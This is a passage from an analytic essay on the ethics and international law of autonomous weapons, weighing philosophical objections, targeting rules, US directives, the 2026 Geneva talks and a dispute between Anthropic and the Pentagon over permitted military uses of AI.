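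Skerker and colleagues add that a machine could be more respectful than a soldier, in Nagel's own terms, if it was better at sparing civilians. They also reject Sparrow's comparison with weapons widely held to be evil in themselves, such as poison gas and napalm, because those weapons cause gratuitous suffering and a robot need not. They still agree with Sparrow that something is wrong with autonomous weapons, and they try to explain it by asking why soldiers may kill each other at all.

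Skerker and colleagues base their answer on the moral equality of combatants, the view that soldiers on both sides may attack each other whichever side is in the right. By taking on their role, soldiers on each side give up part of their normal right not to be killed, but only towards enemy soldiers who follow the rules of war. Skerker and colleagues think we can understand this practice as if the two sides had agreed to it. It lets each side defend its own people but gives no permission to anyone else, so a civilian who kills a soldier out of curiosity still wrongs him.

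Skerker and colleagues then argue that a soldier can give this permission only to someone capable of having duties. Having duties requires understanding moral rules as moral, and not just as instructions, which requires some grasp of what a life is worth to the person living it. They think people have this grasp because people have plans of their own and know they will die, and they don't believe a machine could have it, even one that followed every rule perfectly.

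An officer cannot pass the permission on to the machine either. A client who lets an accountant read her financial papers has not agreed to his sending them to another firm, and an executive can't hand over a negotiation to his seven-year-old daughter. Skerker and colleagues conclude that an officer who sends an autonomous weapon wrongs the enemy soldiers it targets, however accurately it identifies them, and that all of its human targets are therefore illegitimate. If they are right, every attack the machine makes on a person wrongs someone, even if its error rate is only 5%.

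They also apply the argument to civilians. In their view, civilians must accept some risk of dying as a side effect of lawful attacks, but only when whoever weighs their lives against the military gain can feel the appropriate reluctance. If a machine and an officer both calculated that an attack would kill four civilians and both judged this acceptable, the machine would still wrong those civilians in a way the officer would not.

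Skerker and colleagues use the three kinds of error to answer an objection. A critic might say that a machine good enough to follow the laws of war would have to understand the value of life, so soldiers could give it permission after all. Skerker and colleagues reply that a machine that understands nothing might still follow the rules as well as soldiers do, by making fewer empirical and practical errors.

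Their account has other weaknesses. They grant that a simple autonomous weapon is only a means by which a person kills, so the objection does not apply to it. The objection therefore depends on where a tool stops and a separate decision-maker begins, and they draw no clear line. Their account also implies that improving a weapon's judgment could make it morally worse by turning it from a tool into something that decides.

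It is also unclear why soldiers would refuse this permission if the choice were theirs. A soldier might well prefer facing a machine that reliably recognised a raised hand to facing a frightened nineteen-year-old who might miss it. Skerker and colleagues would answer that a machine can't hold a permission, whatever anyone prefers. But the soldier could instead give the permission to the officer and allow the officer to use the machine, as a client can authorise her accountant to consult another firm. The accountant comparison shows only that the client must consent to this.

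*Burden of Proof in the Autonomous Weapons Debate* (2024) is more dismissive of such arguments, which it says rest on dubious premises. It holds that people who want governments to give up a potentially transformative technology have to prove their case and haven't done so. The objections above probably don't meet that standard. But an army that proposes to kill people in a new way also has to prove that its machines make fewer wrongful attacks.

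### Systematic killing

Arkin counts a machine's lack of emotion as an advantage. Renic and Schwarz (2023), in *Crimes of Dispassion*, find it worrying. They note that systematic killing was part of some of the darkest episodes in history, yet defenders of military AI now present it as desirable. They argue that systematic killing encourages an army to place less value on the people it targets and weakens the moral agency of those who kill.

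The philosopher Günther Anders exchanged letters with Claude Eatherly, a former American pilot who felt immense guilt about his relatively minor part in the bombing of Hiroshima. Anders feared that modern technology let people contribute to terrible acts without knowing it, like small parts in a machine. Eatherly was unusual because he did feel responsible. An officer who activates a thousand drones and sees no video may find it harder to feel that way.

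Part of this objection concerns future errors. If officers who never see the results become less careful about where they send the drones, wrongful attacks will increase, and good enough records would show it. The casualty limits reported from Gaza are consistent with this worry, although people approved those strikes, so the problem can arise without full autonomy. A trial comparing one machine with one platoon over a few weeks would miss such a change, because attitudes in an army may take years to shift.

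The rest of the objection does not depend on errors. Renic and Schwarz could object to an army that killed only lawful targets but had stopped regarding them as people. Defenders can answer that killing driven by emotion also has a terrible record, as the attitudes in the 2006 survey of American troops suggest. Both hesitation and the absence of rage have sometimes saved lives.

### Whether a known error rate means intending to kill civilians

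Mark Swiatek raises an objection about the commander's intention. He considers autonomous weapons that identify people by comparing biometric measurements, such as those of a face, with stored records and calculating how likely a match is. At any workable threshold for accepting a match, some matches will be wrong. Swiatek argues that using such a weapon therefore means deliberately targeting non-combatants, because these errors are a statistically necessary part of how it works.

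Swiatek thinks using the weapon may be justified tactically if it kills fewer non-combatants than soldiers do, but could still violate the requirement of right intention, which he traces from Augustine through canon law and codes of chivalry to the modern law of war. On his account, the weapon's users kill this smaller number deliberately, whereas soldiers kill more non-combatants by accident. He does not reject the technology, but wants people to deal with the problem early so that the technology might fulfil its promise of doing better than soldiers.

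The usual reply is that foreseeing a death is different from intending it. The doctrine of double effect permits some harmful side effects that it would forbid as aims or as means. One test is whether the plan would fail if the harm did not occur. A commander who bombs civilians to terrify a city fails if nobody dies, but one who sends a drone with a 5% error rate still succeeds if it makes no errors, so killing civilians is not part of the plan.

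Simpson and Müller give a medical comparison. Suppose 1 in 1,000 people who take an anti-malarial drug will have hallucinations. The company knows this when it sells the drug but does not intend anyone to hallucinate.

Swiatek's argument is better than this comparison suggests, because the drone aims at the people it misidentifies, so their deaths are not side effects in the ordinary sense. Suppose an officer has a list of 100 men, knows that five are civilians but not which five, and orders attacks on all of them. He intends to kill each man on the list, and five of those men are civilians. It would be strange for him to call their deaths merely a side effect of killing the other 95.

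But the drone's operator does not intend to kill the civilians on the list because they are civilians, and would remove them if he could. The same is true of a general who sends out soldiers knowing that they misidentify 12% of the people they attack. If knowing the error rate turned mistakes into deliberate killings, the general would be responsible for more deliberate killings than the drone's operator. Swiatek's distinction between deliberate and accidental killing would then depend on whether anyone had measured the error rate, so an army could make the same killings count as accidental by not recording its errors.

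So the claim that the commander intends to kill non-combatants is mistaken, or at least no truer of machines than of soldiers. That does not make the deaths permissible. Simpson and Müller distinguish infringing a right from violating it. A civilian whom a drone misidentifies as a fighter has done nothing to lose the right not to be killed, so the attack always infringes that right. It violates the right only if the army ought not to have exposed the civilian to the risk of such an error. The army ought not to have done so if the drone puts civilians in more danger than soldiers would, or if it could feasibly have made the drone more accurate.

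If the drone meets both conditions, there may be nobody to blame for the civilian's death. Simpson and Müller accept this and compare it to a bridge that collapses in a once-in-300-years flood, when a stronger bridge would have wasted money needed elsewhere. They add that the drug company may still owe compensation to patients who suffer side effects, even if it was right to sell the drug. An army could owe similar compensation to the families of people its machines misidentify.

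### The same machine at a 5% error rate

Suppose testers have shown beyond doubt that 5% of a machine's attacks are wrongful. The army can send either the machine or soldiers, and would carry out the same number of attacks with each. The positions differ most clearly when the soldiers' error rate falls from 20% to 5%.

| Position | Soldiers err 20% of the time | Soldiers err 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|
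| Fewest errors (Arkin, Heller) | Send the machine | Errors give no reason to prefer either |
| Unnecessary risk (Blog of the APA) | Send the machine | Send the machine, to protect the soldiers |
| Less risk for civilians (Simpson and Müller) | Send the machine if no group of civilians is in more danger and 5% is the lowest feasible rate | Send the soldiers, because civilians gain nothing from the machine |
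| Right reasons (Purves and colleagues) | There is a strong reason against the machine, but 15 fewer wrongful attacks in 100 may outweigh it | Send the soldiers, unless something else outweighs the missing reasons |
| No wrong reasons (Young) | Send the machine | Send the machine, unless the soldiers are ideal |
| Respect (*Robots and Respect*) | Ban the machine | Ban the machine |
| Permission to kill (Skerker and colleagues) | The machine wrongs everyone it targets; whether the lives saved outweigh this is left open | The machine wrongs everyone it targets and spares no additional civilians |
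| Systematic killing (Renic and Schwarz) | The 5% omits what such killing does to the army and its view of the enemy | The same objection applies |
| Intention (Swiatek) | The five wrongful attacks in 100 are deliberate, even though soldiers would make more | The five wrongful attacks are deliberate |

The type of target also matters. If the machine attacked only uncrewed radars, no lawful attack would involve a decision to kill anyone, and most of the objections about reasons, respect and permission would lose their force. Nearly all the people it killed would be victims of its errors, so the 5% would matter more than anything else about it.

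## What law and military policy demand

Most of international law's targeting rules mainly address one of the three kinds of error (empirical, moral or practical), though the law has no terms for them. The rules are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. The United States and Israel never ratified it, though both accept that some of its rules bind every state by custom.

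| Kind of error | Duty | Article |
|---|---|---|
| Empirical | Do everything feasible to verify the target | 57(2)(a)(i) |
| Empirical | In case of doubt, treat a person as a civilian | 50(1) |
| Empirical | In case of doubt, presume that a house, school or place of worship has no military use | 52(3) |
| Moral | Do not launch an attack if the expected civilian harm is excessive | 51(5)(b), 57(2)(a)(iii) |
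| Practical | Choose means and methods that minimise civilian harm | 57(2)(a)(ii) |
| Practical | Cancel or suspend an attack that turns out to be unlawful | 57(2)(b) |
| Practical | Review new weapons before adopting them | 36 |

### Verifying the target

The people who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify the target. Many states take "feasible" to mean practically possible in the circumstances, including the military circumstances, so a staff with a week to prepare has to check more than a platoon under fire does. An analyst had logged the changes to the school building at Minab years before the strike, which supports the UN investigators' finding that the United States did not do everything feasible.

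An autonomous weapon can do part of the checking. If a commander sends a drone to hunt rocket launchers in a valley, the drone examines each vehicle, but the commander still has to find out whether there are launchers in the valley and how often the drone mistakes lorries for them. Relying on the drone alone may breach the duty to check if a person could easily have watched the video and stopped a mistaken attack.

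The presumption of civilian status applies when doubt remains after these checks. The US Defense Department long denied in its law of war manual that customary international law required such a presumption, but it changed the manual in 2023. The protocol does not specify how much doubt triggers the presumption, but an AWS needs an exact threshold for attacking.

A presumption about doubtful cases also has no effect when the attacker has no doubt. The US Air Force program that was right 25% of the time reported 90% confidence, so a drone using it would have attacked even if programmed to hold fire below 85%. Similarly, the staff at Minab who trusted the target record had little doubt to trigger the presumption.

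### The reasonable commander

Proportionality depends on the harm and military advantage that the attacker expects. In the 2003 trial judgment of General Stanislav Galić, who had commanded Bosnian Serb forces during the siege of Sarajevo, the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia asked whether a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's position, making reasonable use of the available information, could have expected excessive civilian casualties. Lawyers often call this the reasonable commander standard.

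By this standard, a commander who has good evidence that an attack on a headquarters will kill two civilians makes an empirical mistake if it kills twenty, but does not break the rule just because of the extra deaths. A commander who expects to kill twenty people to destroy a lorry of blankets does break the rule, even if nobody turns out to be there.

Reasonable commanders can disagree, so the law identifies only the clearest moral errors. It also assumes that someone considers the particular attack. An officer who launches an AWS may instead approve a class of attacks, such as any strike on a launcher for which the software estimates no more than two civilian deaths. That limit might be reasonable for an hour in an empty valley but not in a town on market day, so the officer has to judge the place and duration as well as the limit.

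### Choosing, stopping and reviewing weapons

If an officer could destroy a launcher equally well with a guided bomb or an artillery barrage, Article 57 requires the officer to choose the one that endangers fewer civilians, as far as feasible. This helps prevent practical errors because accurate weapons miss less often, although an officer who breaks the rule has usually made a faulty decision.

The same rule could one day favour autonomous weapons. If a machine reliably harmed fewer civilians than a platoon and was just as available, an officer would need a good reason to send the platoon. This resembles the argument that armies should use whichever weapon or unit makes the fewest wrongful attacks, but the law leaves more room for military needs.

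Attackers must cancel or suspend an attack if "it becomes apparent" that the target is unlawful or the harm would be excessive. The F-15E crew who steered away from the church in Serbia did this. When a drone has lost its radio link, its operator cannot see that either is the case, and the treaty does not cover what a machine detects. An officer who launches a weapon that nobody can recall should therefore need stronger grounds to believe that the scene will not change.

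Article 36 requires a state to determine whether a new weapon would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. It does not prescribe a method or require the state to publish the result. Unlike a review of a rifle, which stays useful for years, a review of recognition software may be out of date after one update or when the army moves from desert to snow.

The United States is speeding up some of these reviews. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, a memo that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed on 28 September 2026 gives lawyers ten days to review a counter-drone weapon once they have the necessary information. It also bars the services from repeating a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates new risk. Hegseth issued a corrected copy in November, according to Vincent's (2026) *Hegseth issues ‘corrected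 copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*. Faster review is easier to defend for counter-drone weapons than for weapons that target people, because drones usually carry nobody, but defensive weapons can still kill people in error, as Patriot batteries did when they killed three airmen in 2003.

### Mistakes of fact and mistakes of law

Suppose a soldier destroys a bus that he honestly takes for a troop carrier. The Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, excuses a mistake of fact if it removes the intent or knowledge that the crime requires. The soldier did not mean to attack civilians, so he would probably not be guilty of intentionally attacking them. Many national courts also ask whether such a mistake was reasonable.

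A mistake about the law rarely excuses anyone. A soldier who shoots a man he knows is wounded and helpless is guilty even if he thinks the law allows it. The statute makes narrow exceptions, for example for some soldiers who obey an order that is not obviously unlawful.

Empirical errors correspond closely to mistakes of fact. But moral errors correspond only partly to mistakes of law, because some involve no mistaken belief at all, as when a pilot bombs a clinic knowing that it is illegal.

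Proportionality is unusual because a moral error may excuse a commander much as a mistake of fact does. The court can convict only if the expected harm was "clearly excessive", and its official list of the elements of each crime requires that the commander judged it to be so. A commander who knew all the facts but sincerely thought twenty deaths acceptable for a load of blankets might escape conviction, although judges could refuse to believe him.

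Practical errors are usually accidents. If a missile's fin jams and the missile hits a campsite, nobody intended to attack the campers, so there is normally no war crime. Someone who knew about the fault and fired anyway would be harder to excuse.

### Whether mistakes leave nobody accountable

Kevin Jon Heller uses these rules to answer the objection that autonomous weapons would create an accountability gap, in which civilians would die and no court could convict anyone. He points out that the gap already exists, because a soldier who genuinely mistakes a civilian vehicle for a tank commits no crime. The objection therefore holds only if autonomous weapons would widen the gap, and he expects them to misidentify fewer targets than soldiers do.

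In *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (2025), the legal scholar Marta Bo rejects the comparison between humans and autonomous weapons. Armies mostly use AI in combination with people, and the errors of each lead to errors by the other. Labellers' assumptions affect what the software identifies, and its output then affects what an officer approves. Bo doubts that anyone can separate machine errors from human errors clearly enough to compare the two accountability gaps.

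She also denies that the existing gap is inevitable. Drawing on work by Oona Hathaway and Azmat Khan, she describes how everyone involved in an air strike can blame someone else. The analyst who estimates casualties feels pressure from the commander, the commander trusts the estimate, and both blame the intelligence. Calling the result a mistake can hide the fact that the system keeps producing such results.

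No court had prosecuted anyone for a war crime committed with AI-enabled targeting when Bo wrote, so she looked at accidents involving aircraft and self-driving cars. In some of these, blame stayed with the nearest human operator even as automated systems took over more control. She expects war crimes cases to depend increasingly on failures to supervise and on whether the risk was foreseeable. Programmers and the people who review new weapons might then be liable too, though she thinks it could be impossible to prove what caused an opaque system's error.

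Her argument is strong against treating every death as an unforeseeable accident, especially when an army has skipped its own checks. It does not refute Heller's point about a soldier, or a weapon's user, who took every reasonable care. Convicting that person would punish them for bad luck.

Others reply that the state remains responsible even when no individual is guilty. Article 91 of the protocol makes a state responsible for everything its armed forces do, and the state may have to pay compensation for violations. This helps the victims of errors with many small causes, because they do not need to find one person to blame. But the state must still have broken a rule, which is clearer when its forces were careless. Lawyers disagree about whether an honest mistake breaks a rule if the forces did everything feasible to verify the target.

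### The American directive

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), or Directive 3000.09, sets out American policy. As Lawfare explains, the directive prohibits no type of weapon and only determines which ones need extra review, though people inside and outside the Pentagon often mistake it for a ban.

The directive defines a failure as an actual or perceived loss of intended functionality, or a system's inability to perform as its designers intended. Possible causes include human error, coding errors, jamming, decoys and unanticipated situations on the battlefield. This definition covers most empirical and practical errors, but it does not clearly cover a moral error built into the design. If an army allows a drone to kill up to thirty civilians to destroy any lorry, the drone that bombs the lorry carrying blankets is working as intended.

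An unintended engagement is the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to target. It includes collateral damage beyond what the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow. An engagement can be unintended without being wrongful, as when a drone sent to destroy tanks instead hits an army lorry that is also a lawful target. A deliberate attack on a civilian filling station is wrongful but intended. The Minab strike could be described as intended or unintended, since the Americans appear to have hit the building they chose without meaning to choose a school.

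Testing has to be realistic, with adversaries who adapt and use countermeasures, and testers must look for unanticipated behaviour. A weapon must complete its attack within the time and area its commander intended, or stop or get an operator's input. After a software change, testers check that important safety features still work. The armed services have to monitor changes in a weapon's surroundings that call for more testing, which could help when a drone trained in the desert is sent into snow.

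Three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development, and again before fielding. A substantial change to the algorithms, targets or setting can require a new review. The main exceptions are supervised weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles by attacking objects rather than people. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can also waive the review for urgent military need. In 2019 a spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had yet needed the review under the earlier version of the directive.

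The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update to the directive within 90 days and a review every year. EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) dates the memorandum to 5 June, so the deadline passed on 3 September. No new version seems to have appeared publicly.

The memorandum defines reliability as performing as required under given conditions, and robustness as maintaining performance under varied conditions, including unintended ones. By these definitions, the Air Force program that detected missiles from one angle but not from another was fairly reliable but not robust.

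The Pentagon had already revised its targeting doctrine in April without announcing it. *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, says the new text foresees AI initiating actions while people monitor them, and warns that future wars may require completely autonomous systems. The doctrine also acknowledges that relying on AI alone raises serious moral and legal dilemmas. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously.

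### Whether any rule sets an error rate

Neither Additional Protocol I nor the American directive gives a maximum error rate. The directive requires only that the risk of unintended engagements fall to "acceptable levels" while the weapon remains effective. It makes one official responsible for overseeing work on minimum thresholds of risk and reliability, but sets none. States do not agree on a figure. Bo asks whether an error rate of 50%, or of 70%, would make a weapon indiscriminate by nature, and finds no settled answer.

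A single limit for all settings would not work well, because the proportion of fighters among the people present varies. If a rule allowed at most 1% of the people attacked to be civilians, software that met it where half the people present are fighters could far exceed the limit in a town where few are. The limit would have to apply to a particular weapon on a particular mission.

Arthur Holland Michel, whom Bo quotes, also objects that getting 99.9% of cases right is not enough if an army cannot explain how it applies the law in the rest. That is a good reason to require more than a number, but someone should still have to state a rate before launch. Otherwise, an official can call almost any result acceptable afterwards.

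### Limits on targets, places and time

States can reduce errors without agreeing on an acceptable error rate by restricting what a weapon attacks, where and for how long. Limiting the weapon to objects that are military by nature, such as radars and warships, avoids the hardest questions about who counts as a combatant. Limiting the area can exclude homes and roads, which reduces false positives and the number of bystanders. With fewer bystanders present, fewer attacks require proportionality judgments, which reduces moral errors.

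Time limits on a weapon's operation reduce the chance that the facts will change before it strikes. Suppose a civilian lorry parks beside an enemy radar about once every ten hours, at random. The chance that one will arrive during a HARM missile's flight of four and a half minutes is less than 1%, compared with about 22% during a Harpy's search of two and a half hours.

The Red Cross wants such limits for weapons that attack objects, and a ban on those that target people. It has given two main reasons since 2021. The ethical reason is that no one should die because sensor data matched a stored profile. The legal reason is that people gain and lose protection through what they do, for example by surrendering, and a weapon has to detect this in time. Much better detection of surrender could weaken the legal reason, but it would not weaken the ethical one.

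The ban would cover drones like those in the Bakhmut test, which targeted soldiers. It might not cover the drone that killed three people in Zaporizhzhia, because its apparent targets were propane tanks. A rule restricting autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature would have prohibited that attack, since a filling station becomes a military objective only through its use.

The Red Cross would also ban weapons whose effects nobody can adequately predict. Castellanos-Jankiewicz goes further and suggests that Article 57 already requires people to predict and explain a weapon's choices fully. That overstates the article, which requires feasible precautions and an estimate of the harm. People planning an attack may be able to make that estimate for a weapon with a well-measured 5% error rate, even though nobody knows which attacks will go wrong, but not for one whose error rate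 changes without warning.

### The Geneva talks in 2026

The main negotiations take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. The UN's *Provisional agenda* scheduled meetings of the treaty's expert group in March and from 31 August to 4 September 2026. The group's task was to agree on elements of an instrument without deciding whether it would be binding.

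By December 2025, the experts had provisionally agreed to characterise autonomous weapons as those able to identify, select and engage a target without intervention (GGE on LAWS, *Rolling text*, 2025). This requires slightly more than the usual definition, which doesn't mention identifying the target. According to Stop Killer Robots' *Box V* (2026), a campaign group's statement to the experts, the draft in March recognised that nobody can transfer responsibility to a machine. Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted more than 70 states that were ready by August to negotiate on the basis of the experts' text.

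According to Castellanos-Jankiewicz, the report that went to the November conference covers human control before and during deployment. He objects that once jamming cuts the link, the only human control left is what people did before launch, when they chose a category of target without seeing the actual object. The problem is real, but before launch people can still limit the area and time in which the weapon operates, and refuse to use it where jamming is likely. He also criticises the report for assigning no responsibility to the companies that build these systems.

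The review conference ended on 21 November without setting any standard for reliability, predictability or human judgment. It gave the experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether that instrument should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) reports that nearly 100 states wanted a binding treaty soon, but that the United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding commitments and any one state can block a decision. The Red Cross regretted the outcome and repeated its call for a ban on autonomous weapons that are unpredictable and those that target people.

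### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

Reliability was also at issue in a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic in February 2026. The Pentagon wanted to use the company's model, Claude, for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave the company's reasons in a public statement that month. He wrote that the most advanced AI systems were not yet reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons, and that they could not be relied on to show the judgment of trained troops. The first claim could cover all three kinds of error, while the second mainly concerns moral errors. He left open the future use of such weapons, saying that they might prove important for national defence.

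The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, replied that the department had no interest in using AI for weapons that operate without human involvement, but would not let a company dictate its operational decisions. He did not claim that the models were reliable enough, so the two sides disagreed less about how well Claude performs than about who gets to decide when it performs well enough. Neither side gave an error rate that would settle the matter.

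Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, connects the order to update Directive 3000.09 with this dispute. The June White House memorandum requires military AI to be reliable, robust and controllable. It also requires the government to ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can block or disable an AI system that troops depend on. This leaves the government to judge whether a system is reliable enough, and a supplier that disagrees may have to settle the matter before signing a contract.
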